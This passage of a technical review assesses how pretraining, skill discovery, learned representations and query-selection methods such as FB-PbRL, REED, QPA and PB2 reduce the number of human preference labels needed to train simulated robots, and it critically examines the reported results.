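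With 1,400 labels and 2 million steps of pretraining, SRSD generally did better than CIC and two other methods that discover skills without feedback. With only 40 labels, its skills beat those of one of these methods before any further training. The researchers also tested human labels by labelling 400 clips themselves for a simple two-dimensional navigation task, which took about 20 minutes. Their labels differed from the simulated labeller's 30% of the time, but the resulting skills looked similar.

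The relevant behaviours in the main experiments were the same tasks on which the agents were later tested. SRSD had thus received 1,400 labels about those tasks, or 350 per task, while the unguided methods had received none. PEBBLE's entire budget for a walking task was at most 1,400 labels. SRSD's first phase therefore required human effort, and under a fixed budget its labels would leave fewer for the later comparisons.

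### Guiding skill discovery with fewer labels

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 labels for most tasks and 100 for tasks with camera images. It builds on METRA, which learns a map of states where each step moves the robot a distance of at most about 1. METRA rewards each skill for travelling as far as possible in its own direction on this map. The skills therefore reach a wide range of states, including ones where nobody wants the robot to go.

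COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by a weight that depends on the labels. The teacher marks single clips of 20 steps as bad, neutral or good. If $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances on the map from a state $s$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good states, the weight is

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

A state at distances 3, 1 and 2 gets a weight of 1.15. A state very close to a bad one, at distances 0.1, 2 and 3, gets 0.22, so the same movement there receives about a fifth of the reward. The system doesn't need a separate network to interpret the labels, which matters when there are so few labels. A competing method that trained such a network did about as well on one Ant task and far worse on another.

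Luan and colleagues tested the four-legged Ant with three rules: stay in the northern area, stay within a certain range, or avoid certain holes. Safe coverage counts the squares of ground that the skills reach, adding 1 for each permitted square and subtracting 1 for each forbidden one. The skill scores come from movement tasks that penalise entering forbidden areas, with no further training:

| Measure | Task | METRA, no labels | COLLIE, 40 labels |
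|---|---|---|---|
| Safe coverage | North | -1,426 | 1,333 |
| | Range | -1,247 | 362 |
| | Holes | 1,179 | 1,149 |
| Average skill | North | -1,897 | 1,054 |
| | Range | -1,149 | -913 |
| | Holes | 224 | 651 |
| Best skill | North | 1,249 | 1,460 |
| | Range | 265 | 674 |
| | Holes | 1,193 | 1,252 |

Unguided skills look hopeless on two of the three tasks when judged by coverage, but much better when judged by the best skill. On the North task, METRA's average skill is terrible, but its best one scores 1,249 against COLLIE's 1,460, and the two are close on the task with holes. A method such as S-EPOA needs only one good skill to start from, so unguided pretraining may be adequate even when most of its skills are useless. The method would still need labels to find that skill, which the researchers here found using the true reward.

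Even 10 or 20 labels helped a good deal. Coverage on the North task was 801 with 10 labels and 1,036 with 20, although both figures varied widely between runs. On the Range task, people labelled drawings of the Ant's paths, 40 for each of five runs. Coverage was 361 with their labels and 362 with a scripted teacher. Both tasks are about where the robot goes, which a person can judge from a map. Preferences about how it moves may take more labels.

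Labels also couldn't get the Ant to places that METRA's skills never reached. In the task with holes, the skills left the ground behind the holes unexplored. Luan and colleagues separately tried replacing the labels with perfect guidance and doubling the size of the skill vector, but neither change fixed this. The cause was METRA's reward, which favours going far in one direction over turning behind an obstacle.

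Earlier work found that a few labels aren't always enough. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) learned a reward from ordinary comparisons and added it to the reward for distinct skills. Training began with a short phase without feedback, modelled on PEBBLE's. In a room with four hazards, skills guided by the learned reward mostly avoided the hazards, while unguided skills spread everywhere. A controller that used the guided skills to reach random goals succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average hazard cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for the unguided skills. With only 40 labels, however, the guided skills avoided the hazards no better than the unguided ones.

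In that navigation test, the unguided skills scored slightly higher on the controller's reward but did worse on a requirement that the reward omitted. A benchmark that scores skills by task reward alone would not detect this shortcoming, but a person comparing clips probably would.

### Skills from existing recordings

These three studies guide the skills and then test them with a task's true reward, so they don't show how many comparisons an agent would need afterwards. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) collected labels in both phases, but their robot learned its skills from recordings instead of by exploring. The recordings came from a robot arm in a simulated kitchen and mixed 601 expert trajectories of actions such as opening a microwave with 601 trajectories of random movement.

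A simulated labeller first marked 120 of these trajectories, a tenth of the total, as structured or noisy. A classifier trained on these labels estimated how likely a person would be to approve of each remaining trajectory. Wang and colleagues then trained a network to compress sequences of 10 actions into skills, giving more weight to trajectories with higher estimates. For each new task, the agent chose among these skills, and a reward model was trained on comparisons between sequences of skills.

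On five of six kitchen tasks, the agent eventually matched a strong reference method that had clean expert data and the true reward. Some of the tasks required three actions in a row, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet. The agent used 300 to 1,000 further labels for most tasks, and tripling that number made little difference. A version of PEBBLE that first imitated the expert data and then learned from comparisons of single actions did worse.

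Without the 120 early labels, the agent solved none of the six tasks, even though half of its data came from experts. A small amount of human input before the main labelling can therefore help more than a much larger amount later. But those labels only separated purposeful from random movement, which is much easier than judging which of two purposeful movements is better. The result comes from three runs per condition and is better evidence about cleaning up a dataset than about exploration.

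The results also depended heavily on the expert recordings, which someone had to produce. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a 2026 paper that learns skills from the preferences of many people, likewise notes that Skill Preferences uses preferences to specify the task but still needs demonstrations to obtain the skills.

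## Experiments that pretrain representations, dynamics models and reward models

The robot arm in Skill Preferences learned from recordings that included expert movements. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, by Yang, Hsu and colleagues, instead uses recordings of agents that explored without rewards. Their method, FB-PbRL, uses these recordings to learn features that reduce a whole task to one short vector, so it has much less to learn from the labels.

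### How a task becomes one vector

FB-PbRL first learns to predict where an agent will go, before anyone has said which places are good. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a policy π. The successor measure is the expected number of future visits to any set of states $X$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t\in X \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi)$$

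With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted visits to all states add up to 10. If a Cheetah is predicted to spend 8 of these running and 2 lying down after an action, that action is worth 8 under a reward of 1 per step running and 2 under a reward of 1 per step lying down. The same prediction gives the action's value under any reward.

The difficulty is that each policy has its own successor measure, and a new reward calls for a new policy. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, handle this by giving every task a vector $z$ and training a single policy that takes $z$ as an input. They split the successor measure of that policy into two learned parts:

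$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the recorded states that are $s'$. The forward part $F$ depends on where the agent starts and which task it is pursuing. The backward part $B$ depends only on where it ends up. Multiplying by the reward and summing over all $s'$ gives the value of the action:

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big]$$

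The reward function now enters the calculation only through $z$, the average over recorded states of the reward times the backward features $B$. Suppose half the recorded states show running, with $B$ = (1.41, 0), and half show lying down, with $B$ = (0, 1.41). A reward of 1 for running and 0 for lying down gives $z$ = (0.71, 0). The forward vector for the Cheetah above is (11.3, 2.8), and its dot product with $z$ is 8, as before.

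Pretraining needs no rewards. The networks learn to make the visits predicted from one state match the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest $F^\top z$ for many different vectors $z$. Half of these vectors point in random directions, and the other half are the features of recorded states, each representing the task of reaching that state. The vectors have 100 dimensions for the Walker and 50 for the Cheetah and the Quadruped.

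### How labels find the vector

Earlier methods of this kind calculated $z$ from the true rewards of some recorded steps. To do without them, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features. Pretraining also keeps those features uncorrelated and on the same scale, and under that condition the weights are simply $z$. If $b$ is the average of $B$ over the steps of a clip, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

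$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{z^\top b_1}}{e^{z^\top b_1}+e^{z^\top b_0}}$$

Each label moves $z$ towards the features of the preferred clip and away from those of the other. With the features frozen, the loss is convex in $z$, so it has no poor local minima.

The vector $z$ can be described more exactly as a very small reward model, since it assigns the reward $z^\top B(s)$ to every state, although the paper describes the method as doing without a reward model. It has at most 100 weights, while PEBBLE's reward network has at least 65,000. For frozen features, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the length of $z$ and $n$ is the number of labels. The bound holds only if the compared clips differ in every direction of the feature space. It also includes an error from imperfect pretraining that more labels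 cannot remove.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the features can express the reward by fitting the true rewards of 10,000 recorded steps with a weighted sum of the features. They found mean squared errors between 0.0004 and 0.058, which they call extremely low. The largest error, for Cheetah walking, is equivalent to a typical error of 0.24 on rewards between 0 and 1, though. The errors were far smaller for running, but exploratory recordings probably contain little fast running, so there may have been little variation in reward to fit.

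The simpler version of FB-PbRL freezes everything except $z$. The full version keeps training the features and the policy together with $z$, still using only the recordings and the labels. This helps because the pretrained policy was trained on many tasks, but the $z$ fitted to the labels may represent a task unlike any of them.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 16 tasks, four each for the Cheetah, the Walker, the Quadruped and PointMass, a dot that must reach the centre of one of four rooms. The recordings hold 5 million steps for each body and come from a curiosity method. A scripted teacher labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips, and each condition had five runs. Five rival methods learned from the same recordings, and two of them could choose their own queries. These are the average scores over each body's four tasks:

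| Body | Best rival | FB-PbRL, frozen | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | Frozen features with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

(The paper prints 345 for the frozen Cheetah agent, but its four scores average 424.)

The fine-tuned version scored above 800, the control suite's threshold for a good score, on 8 of the 16 tasks. The rival methods did so only on Quadruped standing. The last column shows the same kind of pretrained agent with $z$ calculated from the true rewards of 10,000 steps. On the Cheetah and the Quadruped, the $z$ found from labels was at least as good as the one from true rewards. On the Walker and PointMass it was much worse, although the labelled clips covered many more than 10,000 steps.

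Every method learned from the same recordings, so the experiment tests what a method learns from existing exploration data, not whether exploring helps. The gap between FB-PbRL and the other five methods may also have little to do with labels. Those five all scored between 233 and 254 on the Walker, although they use labels in very different ways. Something else probably limited their scores, perhaps the difficulty of learning any policy from exploratory recordings. Training one of their policies on the true reward would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such run.

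One variant separates the effect of the features from that of the method of finding $z$. It used an ordinary reward network, trained on the 2,000 labels, to guide the pretrained forward-backward networks. It scored 537 on the Cheetah, 601 on the Walker and 714 on the Quadruped, below the full method but above every competing method. Much of the lead therefore comes from forward-backward learning itself, and finding $z$ directly adds to it.

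Performance fell slowly as the number of labels decreased. In this test, the teacher compared 400 clips of only 25 steps each. Cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped score by about 10%, which would leave it at roughly 740, still above the best rival with 2,000 pairs. This suggests the method needs a tenth of the labels, although it is still unclear what limited the rivals. The test may also understate the value of extra labels. With 2,000 pairs, each clip appears in ten comparisons on average, so the additional labels mostly compare the same 400 clips again.

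The experiments lack an agent that uses the forward-backward method without pretraining, at the same label budgets. The closest they come to testing an agent that does its own exploring is a small experiment on the Quadruped, where an online version of FB-PbRL averaged 665 and Preference PPO averaged 284. PEBBLE would have been a stronger baseline.

The method also needs a lot of machine time. Learning all four Walker tasks took 68.5 hours on a GPU, including 18.5 hours of shared pretraining. The strongest competing method on Walker took 44 hours. A physical robot that performed 50 steps in 1.5 seconds would need to move for almost 42 hours to record 5 million steps.

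### Poor coverage and human labels

The fine-tuned agent scored 6 out of 1,000 when the goal was in PointMass's bottom-right room and 927 when it was in the top-left room, where episodes begin. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage. The curiosity method had spent most of its time near the start and rarely entered the bottom-right room, so the recordings contained too little data for the agent to learn how to reach it.

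Poor coverage also makes the labels less informative. The reward in PointMass is close to zero away from the goal, so the researchers did not let the teacher declare ties, which would have made up most of the data. The teacher had to pick a winner even when neither dot had come near the goal. With true rewards, the same kind of pretrained agent reached 236 on this goal, though its runs varied enormously. The recordings were therefore of some use, and part of the failure came from the limited information in the comparisons. More labels on the same clips would probably have changed little.

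Three further tests used labels that people had given in earlier studies. In two of them, a simulated hand turned a pen, with only 100 labelled pairs per test. In the third, a robot arm pressed a button from above, with 200 pairs. On the pen task, FB-PbRL scored 70 with recordings of human demonstrations, while a competing method, DPPO, scored 76. With recordings from a policy that imitated demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 89 and DPPO scored 75. On the button task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, about the same as the 70% for LiRE, another competing method.

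The pen experiments produced good results with few labels, but they are poor evidence about label efficiency because most of the labels contradicted the true reward. The human choices disagreed with it 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other, more often than random choices would. People may have judged by something that the reward omits, but such labels are unlikely to have taught the agent to score well on that reward. The agent probably learned to do so from the recordings, which contain demonstrations or imitations of them, since training for this task included a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The pen experiments also did not involve reward-free exploration.

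### Reward models that predict the next state

A reward model can also learn a representation while the agent is learning its task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) adds a second training objective to PEBBLE's reward network. The method, REED, turns each state and action into a set of features. One linear layer predicts the reward from these features and is trained on the labels, while another predicts the features of the next state and is trained on every step in the replay buffer. Actions that lead to similar results should then get similar features, so a label on one of them also affects the predicted reward for the others.

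They tried two ways to train the prediction. The distillation version trains the network to bring its prediction closer to the true features of the next state. The contrastive version trains it to pick out the true next state from the others in the batch.

Very little of this training happens before the first label. The agent explores for 9,000 steps, then queries the teacher every 20,000 steps on the Walker and the Cheetah, every 30,000 on the Quadruped and every 5,000 on the arm. The network trains on next states before each batch of queries. On the Walker, it has about 9,000 steps to learn from before the first session and about 190,000 before the tenth and last. REED's extra learning uses no labels or rewards, but about 95% of its data is collected after labelling has begun. The PEBBLE agents in the comparison also explored for 9,000 steps, so exploration cannot explain the difference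 between the two methods.

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED improves efficiency by an order of magnitude, matching with 50 labels what existing methods achieve with 500. Their own results support this only in part. The scores below are averages over training, relative to an agent that learned from the true reward:

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels |
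|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped walking | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

With 50 labels, REED scores much higher than PEBBLE does with 50 in five of the six cases, but only the distillation version on the Quadruped reaches the score PEBBLE gets with 500.

A fourfold saving is easier to defend. On the Walker, contrastive REED scored 0.85 with 250 labels, and PEBBLE needed 1,000 to match that. On the Quadruped, both versions of REED scored 1.1 with 500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.94 with 2,000. Each condition had ten runs and used a perfect scripted teacher. Unlike most of the earlier results, these compare scores at different label budgets.

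On the robot arm, the gains may come from the design of REED's network rather than from next-state prediction. REED processes the state and the action separately before combining them, and Metcalf and colleagues also tested this network without next-state prediction. For pressing a button with 2,500 labels, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for contrastive REED and 0.37 for PEBBLE. It stayed ahead of REED at all four label budgets, so predicting the next state does not seem to have helped on that task. Metcalf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the redesign makes no meaningful difference, which fits the Walker results, where the redesigned network did slightly worse than PEBBLE's.

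The distillation version failed completely on the arm. Arm states are so similar that the network could satisfy its objective by giving every state the same features. A longer exploration phase with more varied movement might prevent this, and might also give the network a better representation before the first label. Metcalf and colleagues did not vary the length of the exploration phase.

### Learning the dynamics without people

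REED predicts next states only to improve the reward model's features. A full dynamics model can also generate clips of behaviour that the robot never performed. ReQueST (Reddy and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned dynamics model to generate behaviour for people to judge, so they can evaluate a dangerous situation without the agent entering it. In 2023, Liu, Datta and colleagues applied learned dynamics models to preference-based learning, where generated clips can also serve as queries.

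Training such a model requires only records of what happened after each action, so it counts as unsupervised unless the records come from demonstrations or from agents trained on a reward. The model can reduce the labels needed only if its imagined clips are more informative than real ones. They could also be less informative, because a flawed model may generate physically impossible movements, and labels on those provide little information about the task.

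*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead uses human feedback to correct the dynamics model. A teacher compares two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a clip's predicted return with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model, so training on the answers makes realistic transitions more likely. The instruction to judge realism matters because a labeller asked about the task might prefer an agent that reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

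They compared 1,000,000 such labels with ordinary training on 1,000 observed transitions, in four small grid puzzles with a scripted teacher that knew the right answer:

| Puzzle | Error with 1,000 transitions | Error with 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles | 0.6622 | 0.0105 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 (merging tiles) | 1.2063 | 1.2024 |

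In Sokoban and 2048, a million labels taught the model about as much as a thousand transitions, though labels did much better on the sliding tiles. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need more than 1,300 hours to provide a million, while a robot recording 50 transitions every 1.5 seconds would collect a thousand in half a minute. The puzzles are far simpler than controlling a walking robot, but labels and transitions again produced nearly equal errors on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with continuous states.

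The gap arises because an observed transition gives the whole next state, while a label gives at most one bit about which of two guesses is closer. This matches the theoretical bounds, which separate the data needed to learn dynamics from the data needed to learn a reward. Where a robot can move freely, it should learn the dynamics from its own experience, and people should answer questions only about what it cannot learn that way.

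Human labels may still be useful for correcting a learned dynamics model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of a maze on 500 transitions, then asked for 1,600 labels, concentrating on the places where the models disagreed. The share of correct predictions rose from 88% to 97%, compared with 93% when they chose the places at random. Labels could be worthwhile where collecting more transitions is dangerous or impossible. In a simulator, 1,600 more transitions would be very easy to collect, and the experiments do not compare the labels with extra transitions.

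### Giving the reward model a head start

All the methods so far leave the reward itself unknown until the first label. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start to fill it in earlier by assuming that random behaviour is bad. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, adds these steps before the first query:

1. An agent acts at random for 50,000 steps.
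2. The system assigns every one of these steps the lowest reward the environment can give, usually 0.
3. The reward model trains to predict that reward for them.
4. The learning agent receives the same steps in its replay buffer, then acts and learns for a while.
5. The teacher's first queries use clips from step 4 and leave out the random ones.

The reward model has thus already learned that twitching is worthless, so people don't need to use their first answers to teach it this. Ordinary comparisons teach this poorly, because a person choosing between two twitching clips can only indicate which is slightly better. RIME's warm start, by contrast, leaves the reward model giving higher rewards to unfamiliar states.

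This phase still needs some human supervision. No one labels individual clips, but someone has to know the lowest possible reward and decide that the collected behaviour deserves it. That single judgement covers 50,000 steps, so it takes very little effort, but it can be wrong. When Muslimani and Taylor checked the true rewards of random behaviour, the Cheetah never earned more than 0.007 per step and the Walker never more than 0.3. The Quadruped sometimes earned almost 1, the maximum, but the reward model was still trained on labels of zero for those steps.

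They added the method to PEBBLE and three of its successors on nine tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs per condition. It significantly improved either the final score or the average over training in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such improvements. The methods without it received the same 50,000 random steps, so the gain comes from the assumed reward, the additional practice in step 4, or both, rather than from extra data. In a related test on the Walker, where the teacher rated single clips instead of comparing two, using both parts worked better than using either alone.

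The recordings can come from a different task. For Walker walking, steps from a half-trained agent learning to stand worked about as well as random steps from the walking task. But that agent had learned from a true reward, so this version is less reward-free.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a trial with 16 people, 12 of whom had a background in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Each person gave labels to one agent with the pretraining and one PEBBLE agent without it. Seven people trained a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 comparisons for each agent. Twelve trained a cart to do the same with a pole, using 48 comparisons, and three people did both tasks. Sessions took 60 to 90 minutes. On both tasks, the pretrained agents did significantly better on at least one of the two measures. On the cart task, they did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones.

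This is direct evidence that pretraining helps when people give the labels, which most experiments in this field lack. It does not show how many labels pretraining saves, because both agents always received the same number. The tasks are also much easier than making a robot walk, and the researchers picked them because they need few labels. The instructions may also have helped, because they told people to prefer the clip in which the pole had swung higher, even when neither agent was doing well. This gave labellers a rule for the early pairs that are hardest to judge.

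The trial found no significant differences between groups of labellers, but it was too small to rule them out. On the pendulum, agents averaged 642 when their labeller had a computer science background and 328 when the labeller did not, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

Few-shot preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2022, gives the reward model a larger head start by training it on comparisons from earlier tasks, so that it can adapt to a new task from a small number of labels. This can reduce the labels needed for the new task, but the pretraining is supervised, because the labels for the earlier comparisons have to come from a person or a known reward function. Those labels should be included in the total label count unless they already exist or many later tasks will share them.

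## Comparisons with methods that explore and choose queries after feedback begins

The methods described so far prepare the agent, its features or its reward model before the main round of labelling. An agent can also explore and choose better queries once labels start to arrive, and the theoretical results suggested that this might save about as many labels. However, only UBP2 starts without PEBBLE's short exploration phase. The other methods, most of which extend PEBBLE, include that phase, so their results show what an agent can gain on top of it.

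### Two early additions to PEBBLE

After its first 9,000 or 10,000 steps, PEBBLE stops rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a new exploration reward from that point on. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models from different random weights and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree:

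$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three predictions. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, σ is 0.3 and the bonus starts at 0.015. This is small next to the mean prediction of 0.5, but it can change which of two states the agent prefers when their predicted rewards are equal. With ρ at 0.0001, the bonus's weight falls by almost two thirds every 10,000 steps. Unlike state entropy, the bonus depends on the labels, because the models disagree most where the labels so far leave the reward uncertain.

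Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six robot arm tasks and to Preference PPO on a seventh, and tested each with a full label budget and with half of it. In all seven cases, the agent with RUNE and half the labels did at least as well as the agent without RUNE and with the full budget. On closing a window, for example, RUNE succeeded 99% of the time with 500 labels and PEBBLE 94% with 1,000. The saving is a rough estimate, because each condition had only five runs, some results varied widely between runs, and several agents had already reached 100%. The comparison is otherwise fair, since both agents explored before the first query and RUNE's bonus takes no extra environment steps.

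In another test, the agent continued to receive a reward for state entropy during the rest of PEBBLE's training. This also made it learn faster, though RUNE helped more. Evidently, the agent had not done all the useful exploration in the initial phase and could still do more after labelling began.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) instead tries to get more training out of each label. When the reward model gives one of two unlabelled clips at least a 99% chance of being preferred, SURF treats that prediction as a label. It also shortens labelled 60-step clips to between 45 and 55 steps and assumes the preference stays the same. On the Walker with 100 labels, each change improved PEBBLE, and the two together improved it further. Among budgets of 50 to 400 labels, the gains were largest at 50 and 100.

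On a window-opening task, SURF with 400 labels matched an agent trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues calculate that PEBBLE needs about six times as many, because Lee and colleagues used 2,500 labels on that task. PEBBLE might have needed fewer, so the real ratio could be smaller. SURF and PEBBLE both began with 10,000 steps of exploration, and SURF's machine-made labels require no extra steps. SURF's saving, like RUNE's, is therefore in addition to whatever that exploration contributes. SURF and RUNE now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods.

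### The objection to wide coverage

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question the assumption that improving a reward model's overall accuracy will produce a better agent. A label may correct the reward model in states the current policy never visits. Once a Walker has learned to stand, for instance, comparing two ways of rolling on the floor won't help it take a step. If this is right, the wide coverage from pretraining could lead to wasted labels.

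A task in which a point must cross a square to reach a goal illustrates the problem. PEBBLE received eight labels, one at a time, on clips of five steps. Whether it chose queries at random or by disagreement, it mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent did much better when the queries came only from its latest behaviour.

Hu and colleagues also give a bound as a possible explanation for this. Like the bound that Cheng and colleagues proved for RIME, it limits how far errors in the predicted reward can build up in the value function. It depends only on errors for the states and actions that the current policy visits. However, the bound covers only how accurately the agent evaluates its current policy. To improve, the agent must also judge actions that it rarely takes, and a reward model trained only on recent behaviour could mislead it about those actions.

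Their method, Query-Policy Alignment or QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws random query pairs from the last 10 episodes on most tasks, whereas PEBBLE chooses from the last 100.
2. While labelling continues, half of each batch for training the value function and policy comes from those recent episodes.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs, much as SURF does.

These are the average scores over five runs with a perfect scripted teacher:

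| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 |
| | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 |
| Quadruped running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 |
| | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 |

On the Walker, QPA with 60 labels beat PEBBLE with 150. On the Cheetah, it did about as well with 60 labels as PEBBLE did with 140, and on the Quadruped it did about as well with 600 as PEBBLE did with 1,000. QPA therefore needed roughly 40% to 60% fewer labels than PEBBLE on these tasks, although most of the scores have standard deviations above 100. QPA's lead over SURF was smaller. On three arm tasks, QPA led PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

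All three methods explored for 9,000 steps and then received labels on the same schedule. The learning curves compare them at equal numbers of environment steps. QPA also changes how the agent trains, so not all of its gain comes from its choice of queries. But choosing recent clips improved PEBBLE considerably without QPA's other two changes.

Hu and colleagues also tested their objection by having QPA draw 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole store of past behaviour, and performance fell. They argue that looking for good behaviour among old clips succeeds only by chance and uses up labels that could have improved the current policy.

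### Why early coverage may still help

The best reply to this objection is that broad coverage from exploration and a focus on current behaviour can help at different stages. Old clips may waste labels late in training, but exploratory clips are still recent at the first labelling session. PEBBLE's 9,000 steps of exploration amount to nine episodes on the walking and running tasks, so nearly everything in QPA's ten-episode window is exploratory when labelling begins. On the Walker and the Cheetah, the next session comes 20,000 steps later, when those episodes have left the window, so QPA uses exploratory clips for the first tenth of its labels and clips of current behaviour for the rest.

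Hu and colleagues describe pretraining as compatible with QPA and include it as an optional first step, so their results are weak evidence against a short exploration phase. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that a large store of varied behaviour will keep supplying useful queries throughout training. Measuring what pretraining adds would require running QPA with and without it at the same label budgets.

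### Several policies and very few labels

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB2* that QPA focuses too much on current behaviour. If an agent asks only about what it already does, it can settle on mediocre behaviour and never show the teacher anything better. Their method shares the aim of S-EPOA's skill-based queries, but it trains three agents at once to produce clips that are easy to tell apart.

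The agents share one reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the predicted reward. The other two can also earn a bonus for behaving recognisably:

$$r = \hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i\mid s)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $q(i\mid s)$ is the probability that a discriminator, like the one in DIAYN, assigns to agent $i$ given state $s$. An agent receives the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's. If the anchor's predicted return is 100 and another agent's drops to 85, that agent maximises only the predicted reward until it reaches the threshold again. After each labelling session, the system copies the anchor's networks to the other two agents and suspends the bonus for 5,000 steps, so that all three first adapt to the new reward model.

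PB2 keeps the initial exploration phase. It lasts 9,000 steps on the walking and running tasks and 400 to 900 steps on two simple navigation tasks. Driss and colleagues kept the shared settings the same for the rival methods, so those explored first too. The navigation tasks tested very small budgets, with five runs per condition (higher scores are better, including those below zero):

| Task | Labels | PB2 | QPA | PEBBLE |
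|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | -211 | -406 | -324 |
| | 6 | -141 | -285 | -156 |
| | 8 | -179 | -235 | -196 |
| | 10 | -127 | -112 | -165 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

In the maze, PB2 with 16 labels scored higher than any rival with 20, but with 8 labels it came last. In the open square, QPA overtook it at 10 labels. Many of the standard deviations are between 30 and 80, and QPA's exceed 150 in the open square with 4, 6 and 8 labels, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

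Of the two older methods, PEBBLE, whose queries also cover older behaviour, did better than QPA on both tasks with the fewest labels, but QPA did better with the most. We would expect this if coverage helps early and focus helps later, but it is only weak support because the scores are noisy and the two methods differ in other ways.

On the walking and running tasks, PB2 and QPA did about equally well with a perfect teacher, so a more varied set of agents saved no labels. PB2 did better than QPA when the teacher answered at random whenever two returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one. With this teacher and 100 labels, PB2 scored about 750 on the Walker, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. As with B-Pref's Equal teacher, early queries are still easier for this teacher than they would be for a person, because its threshold shrinks when returns are low.

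PB2 may also have taken more environment steps than the methods it was compared with. Each of its three agents has its own replay buffer and acts at every pretraining step, so 9,000 steps of exploration amount to 27,000 actions. If the 500,000 training steps are counted the same way, PB2 took three times as many environment steps as QPA. Running QPA for 1.5 million steps with the same number of labels would show how much of PB2's advantage comes from the extra steps.

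In another test, Driss and colleagues replaced the diversity bonus with a separate reward model for each of the three agents. The reward models soon became very similar, and the agents did no better than QPA. Reward models may therefore come to agree before there are enough labels to determine what the teacher wants. If so, RUNE's bonus could disappear while there is still something to explore.

### Exploring towards what people prefer

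RUNE directs the agent to states where the reward is uncertain, even if people are unlikely to want it there. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, try to direct a robot arm to places that people seem to prefer but that it has rarely visited. For each position $p$ of the robot's hand, their method computes

$$g(p) = \frac{f_P(p)}{f_E(p)}$$

where $f_P$ is the density of such positions in the preference data and $f_E$ is their density in the agent's experience. A position with densities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets a value of 4, while one with densities of 0.4 and 0.8 gets 0.5. SENIOR rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the predicted reward with a small weight that fades over time. When the task was to lock a door, the agent was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps, but an agent with RUNE was not.

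SENIOR also chooses queries that should be easy to answer. From a random batch, it keeps the 30% of pairs in which the hand moves around most, then selects those whose main directions of movement differ most.

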